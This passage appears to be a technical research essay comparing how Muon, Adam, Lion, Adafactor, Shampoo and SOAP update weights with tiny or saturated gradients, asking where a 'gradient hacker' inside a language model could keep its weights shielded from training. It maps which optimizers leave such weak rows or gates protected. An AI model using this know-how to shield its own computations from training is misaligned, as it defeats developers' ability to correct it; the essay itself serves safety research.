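Muon and other recent optimizers change part of the answer. Developers now use Muon for most of the weights in many large language models. When all the gradients in a weight matrix are tiny, Muon enlarges them about as well as Adam does. But when only one unit in a wide layer has tiny gradients, Muon can leave that unit's incoming weights almost unchanged, while Adam would change them at nearly full speed. Lion, Adafactor, Shampoo and SOAP, four other alternatives to Adam, each leave a different case in which tiny gradients can still protect weights.

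### Which optimizers developers use

Adam and AdamW were the usual choice for about a decade, until Muon appeared in 2024. *On MUON optimization* (2026) reports that the highest-scoring language models whose developers disclosed the optimizer were all trained with Muon, one of its variants or AdamW, and that Muon and its variants were significantly overrepresented. According to NVIDIA, two leading open models, Kimi K2 and GLM-5, were trained with Muon.

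Muon only works on matrices, and developers usually keep AdamW for some of those too. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it used Muon for the majority of the model's modules because it converged faster and made training more stable. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of notes on that report, the embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens), the output layer and the normalization parameters stayed on AdamW. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese models, reports nearly the same split, chosen after a pilot run on 25 billion tokens in which the size of the gradient varied less with Muon. *MuonIO* (2026) proposes a new rule for the embeddings and output layer, with AdamW on those layers as the baseline.

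A gate in a Muon-trained model may therefore still depend on AdamW, which updates any trainable bias in the gate's logit. The 1.2-billion-parameter runs in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) used an epsilon of 10⁻¹⁵ and a learning rate of 0.0012 for the AdamW group. At that rate, a steady gradient would bring a bias from z = 20 to 0 in about 17,000 steps. Some language models have no biases, however, so their gates depend only on weights that Muon updates.

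### How Muon turns a gradient into a step

Muon treats each weight matrix as a unit. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each linking one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output, and the singular values are the strengths of those patterns. Muon keeps the patterns in the gradient but makes their strengths nearly equal. For a weight matrix W with gradient G, *Gram Newton-Schulz* gives the steps as follows:

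1. M ← μ·M + G
2. X ← M / (‖M‖ + 10⁻⁷)
3. Repeat five times: X ← 3.4445·X − 4.7750·XXᵀX + 2.0315·(XXᵀ)²X
4. W ← W − η·X

Line 1 is ordinary momentum, with μ setting how much of the old average to keep. Line 2 divides the matrix by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that every singular value lies between 0 and 1. Line 3 is the Newton-Schulz iteration. It leaves the patterns alone and replaces each singular value s with

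3.4445·s − 4.7750·s³ + 2.0315·s⁵

Repeating this brings the singular values only roughly to 1. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) describes the resulting values as spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. If they all reached exactly 1, the result would be the orthogonalized matrix, which Muon approximates.

### A whole matrix of tiny gradients

If saturation shrinks every gradient in a matrix by a factor of a million, line 2 cancels the factor, because the norm shrinks by the same amount. The small constant matters only when the norm of the whole matrix is near 10⁻⁷. In a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, that means a typical entry of about 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹, 150 times smaller than Adam's default epsilon. A gradient hacker that filled an entire matrix would thus have less protection under Muon than under Adam with its default settings.

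### A weak direction inside a strong matrix

When a pattern's normalized singular value s is very small, the cubic and fifth-power terms are negligible and each iteration multiplies s by about 3.4445. Five iterations multiply it by about 3.4445⁵, or 485. Muon can't amplify a weak pattern by more than this after dividing by the norm, so a pattern with s below about 0.002 gets a smaller step than the others.

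According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train*, DeepSeek runs ten iterations in two stages, eight with the coefficients above and two with a gentler set whose first coefficient is 2. The limit is then 3.4445⁸ × 2², or about 79,000. The table gives the singular value that each version produces, assuming exact arithmetic.

| Singular value after dividing by the norm | After 5 iterations | After DeepSeek's 10 iterations |
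|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.048 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00048 | 0.079 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000048 | 0.00079 |

Muon can train a weak pattern in a weight matrix that Adam misses. Suppose the gradient of a two-by-two matrix is 0.5005 for the two weights on the diagonal and 0.4995 for the other two. Its singular values are 1, for the pattern that adds the two inputs, and 0.001, for the pattern that takes their difference. Because the four entries are almost equal, Adam with steady gradients moves all four weights by one learning rate, which changes only the response to the sum. Muon turns the singular values into about 0.70 and 0.47, so it trains the weak pattern at two thirds of the speed of the strong one.

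This matters for a gate that shares its weights with other computations. Adam leaves such a gate protected from its own gradient, but Muon can separate the gate's gradient from the others if the other computations use different directions. Kunstner suggests that Muon might extend Adam's remedy for rare words to the inside of the network, where he suspects that gradients form clusters of unequal size. It remains unclear whether Muon trains well because it amplifies weak patterns. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* notes that, in earlier work, random singular values performed almost as well as Muon's nearly equal ones.

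Suppose a score gap of 10 saturates one of a transformer's twelve attention heads, making its gradients 22,000 times smaller than those of the other heads. Suppose also that the heads share a 768 by 768 weight matrix and that their gradients are unrelated. Muon would then give the saturated head's rows about 0.1% of an ordinary update with five iterations and about 13% with the ten that DeepSeek uses. If ordinary gradients were 10⁻⁵, Adam would give those rows about 4% of an ordinary update with an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ and almost all of it with an epsilon of 10⁻¹⁵.

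### One weak unit in a tall matrix

More iterations don't help when the matrix is tall, meaning that it has more rows than columns. In a transformer's dense feed-forward layers, each row of the input matrices holds the incoming weights of one unit, and there are often about four times as many units as inputs. For a tall matrix M, exact orthogonalization gives

M·(MᵀM)^(−1/2)

The factor in brackets depends on all the rows together. With thousands of rows, shrinking one of them barely changes it, so if one unit's gradients shrink by a factor of a million, its update shrinks by about the same factor. For example, orthogonalizing a matrix with two rows and one column, whose entries are 1 and 0.001, only divides both entries by the column's length, so the second stays a thousand times smaller than the first.

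Under Muon, then, a saturated gate in a tall matrix has roughly the protection it would have under SGD. If the logit of an unsaturated unit moved by 0.077 per step, the speed that Adam gave a gate with 768 steady inputs, Muon would need about 11 million steps to close a gate that starts at z = 15. Adam would need about 200. This is consistent with Fernández-Hernández and colleagues' description of Muon and Lion as approximately scale invariant, because their definition rescales the whole gradient at once, while a saturated gate shrinks only its own part of the gradient.

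Dewulf, Pai and colleagues found the same effect in trained models. In *Aurora* (2026), they prove that a row with small gradients gets a small update when the matrix is tall and none of its singular values is close to zero. These small updates can keep a unit from becoming useful, so its gradients and later updates stay small. In their 340-million-parameter model trained with Muon, update sizes fell into two groups, one near the average and one near zero.

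Dewulf and colleagues also looked for dead units in two published models. For Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model, they froze the weights and accumulated gradients for a thousand steps. They counted a unit as dead if, in both input matrices, the squared length of its row in Muon's update was under 1% of the average, and its activations were under 5% of the layer's median. About 5,630 of the model's 524,288 units met this test, mostly in the first ten layers, and nearly all were dead on educational web pages, general web text, code and mathematics alike. In the first layer of Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the 8,192 units were dead. As their theory predicts, they found no such problem in that model's later layers, which consist of many small sublayers with wide matrices.

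Dead units are of little use to a gradient hacker, but a noticeable share of units in later layers of Rnj-1 had small updates and large activations, which is closer to what one would need. These units influence the network while Muon hardly changes their incoming weights. Their gradients may be small because the units have learned something stable and need no correction. Dewulf and colleagues say it is hard to tell such cases apart by analysing a finished model, and they call their whole analysis preliminary.

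Weight decay weakens this protection. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* used Muon with a peak learning rate of 0.002 and a decay coefficient of 0.1 in one group of runs. If the decay is multiplied by the learning rate, as is usual, a weight that gets no other update halves about every 3,500 steps at the peak rate. A gate at z = 15 would fall below z = 4 after 7,000 steps, and its gradient would no longer be tiny. A gradient hacker would need something else in the network to keep renewing the gate's weights.

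The protection would also fade if a developer pretrained with Muon and fine-tuned with AdamW, because a fresh AdamW starts with nearly full steps.

### Versions of Muon that normalize each row

Several variants of Muon remove the gap for weak rows. *NorMuon* keeps a running average of each row's squared update and divides the row by the square root of that average, much as Adam does for each weight. The paper reports training a 1.1-billion-parameter model 11% more efficiently than Muon and 22% more efficiently than Adam. Because the method keeps an average, a unit that saturated suddenly would face the same kind of delay as under Adam.

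Dewulf and colleagues apply the row step only to tall matrices and avoid this delay by using only the current update. This change eliminated dead units in all their training runs. But dividing the rows afterwards undoes some of the orthogonalization, so they also developed Aurora, which alternates between the two operations. At 1.1 billion parameters, Aurora averaged 57.2% on eight standard tests, compared with 56.0% for Muon, and its advantage in training loss grew with the number of units per layer. This modest gain gives developers a performance reason to adopt row normalization.

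The precision of the orthogonalization also matters. In 340-million-parameter models, the usual five iterations missed the exactly orthogonalized matrix by about 16% on average, while two longer versions missed it by about 3% and gave a lower loss. A longer version helps weak patterns in square and wide matrices, but a weak row in a tall matrix needs the row step.

Muon also treats exact zeros differently from Adam. Under Muon, a single weight can move even though its own gradient is zero. For example, orthogonalizing a two-by-two gradient with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) gives the weight with zero gradient an update of −0.45, half the size of the largest entry. A complete row of zeros stays at zero with or without the row step, because every operation in the iteration multiplies that row by something.

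### Lion

*Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* treats Lion, an optimizer found by an automated search over update rules, as a relative of Muon. Lion mixes a running average of past gradients with the current gradient and applies sign descent to the result. This involves no division, so Lion has no epsilon.

Exact zeros still protect a weight under Lion, but only after a long drift. Once the gradient is exactly zero, Lion's running average of the gradient shrinks by 1% a step with the usual settings and keeps its sign. If the average starts at about 10⁻⁵, Lion keeps taking full steps for about 7,500 steps, until the average is too small for ordinary 32-bit numbers. Adam would move about 9 learning rates in total. Noise also slows Lion. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01 with normally distributed noise, the average step is about 7% of the learning rate for Lion and 1% for Adam. Developers usually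 give Lion a smaller learning rate, which offsets some or all of that difference.

### Adafactor

Adafactor uses less memory than Adam because it keeps only one average of squared gradients for each row and each column of a matrix. It estimates the value for each weight by multiplying its row's average by its column's average and dividing by the matrix's average. If all the gradients in a row shrink by the same factor, the estimate shrinks by the square of that factor, so the row still gets full-sized steps. Muon does not give such a row full-sized steps. With Adafactor, a single weak weight in an ordinary row and column stays protected because the other weights in that row and column determine its divisor. This protection helps a gradient hacker only if the gate depends on very few weights, because otherwise the other weights in the row would move the logit. Adafactor adds 10⁻³⁰ to each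 squared gradient, which puts its threshold at a gradient of about 10⁻¹⁵.

### Shampoo and SOAP

Shampoo multiplies the gradient matrix on both sides by matrices that it builds from past gradients. If it used only the current gradient G, its update would be

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) · G · (GᵀG)^(−1/4)

which equals the orthogonalized gradient, as *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* shows. In practice Shampoo builds both matrices from many steps. Suppose the gradients of different rows are uncorrelated from step to step and one row is a million times weaker than the rest. The left-hand matrix then enlarges that row by a factor of a thousand, so its step is still a thousand times smaller than an ordinary one. Shampoo would leave such a row less protected than Muon does, but more than Adam does.

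SOAP uses the same averages to choose new axes for the matrix, then runs Adam along those axes. In the two-by-two example with nearly equal entries, the new axes separate the sum of the inputs from their difference, and Adam gives each a full step. A weak row also gets a nearly full step if its gradients are unrelated to those of the other rows. SOAP so avoids the factor of 485 that limits Muon, and Orvieto and Gower attribute its improvements to this use of Adam. Directions that Adam leaves protected along the new axes stay protected, such as those with gradients far below epsilon. The axes also have to be accurate. An error of one part in a thousand would mix a thousandth of the strong gradient into the weak one, and Adam would then divide by the size of that added part instead of the weak gradient's own size.

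Patitucci and Mokhtari propose MVN-Grad, a different change to Adam that divides by the gradient's spread around its average. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, the average step would be about 10 learning rates, compared with just under one for Adam. A very steady tiny gradient would therefore move a gate faster than under Adam, until its spread became so small that the constants in the denominator limited the step. MVN-Grad matched or beat Adam on small image and language tasks.

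### What each optimizer leaves protected

According to *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026), sign updates, row-normalized updates and Muon's updates are each the steepest possible step under a different measure of matrix size. The choice of measure determines which small gradients the optimizer enlarges.

| Optimizer | Unit of normalization | What stays protected |
|---|---|---|
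| SGD | None | Any weight with a tiny gradient |
| Adam, AdamW | Each weight | Gradients far below epsilon, exact zeros, noisy gradients, a weak gradient on a weight with a stronger use |
| Lion | Each weight, by sign | Exact zeros once the momentum has faded, noisy gradients |
| Adafactor | Each row and column | A single weak weight among stronger neighbours |
| Muon | Whole matrix, then each pattern up to a limit | Weak rows of tall matrices, patterns beyond the limit (485 times with five iterations), rows of exact zeros |
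| NorMuon | As Muon, then each row | A weak pattern spread across strong rows, rows of exact zeros |
| Shampoo | Rows and columns together, using past gradients | Weak rows, in part |
| SOAP | Each entry along rotated axes | Gradients far below epsilon, weak patterns that the axes fail to separate |

The entries describe the update rules without weight decay, and most of them come from calculation.

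### Was Millidge right about better preconditioning?

Millidge predicted that better preconditioners would remove the flat regions where a gradient hacker could stay. For a gate whose logit is a single bias, this holds under every optimizer in the table except SGD, as long as the gradient is above the relevant threshold and not too noisy. For a gate that depends on a row of weights, whether it holds depends on the optimizer. Muon trains language models faster than Adam in many comparisons and can correct imbalances between directions that Adam misses, but it protects a weak row in a tall matrix far more than Adam does. A preconditioner removes a flat region only if it normalizes updates in groups small enough to separate the protected weights from the rest.

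No preconditioner helps against a complete row of zeros, or against a hacker that training has no reason to remove.

The rare-word experiments and the saturated margins of Barron and colleagues support the prediction for Adam and a close relative, but the small row updates that Dewulf and colleagues found count against it for Muon. Nobody appears to have put an active, saturated unit into a network and compared how fast Adam, Muon and SOAP move it. A good place to start would be the units in Rnj-1 with large activations and small updates. Training with Adam for a few thousand steps would show whether those units had a consistent gradient that Muon was failing to follow.
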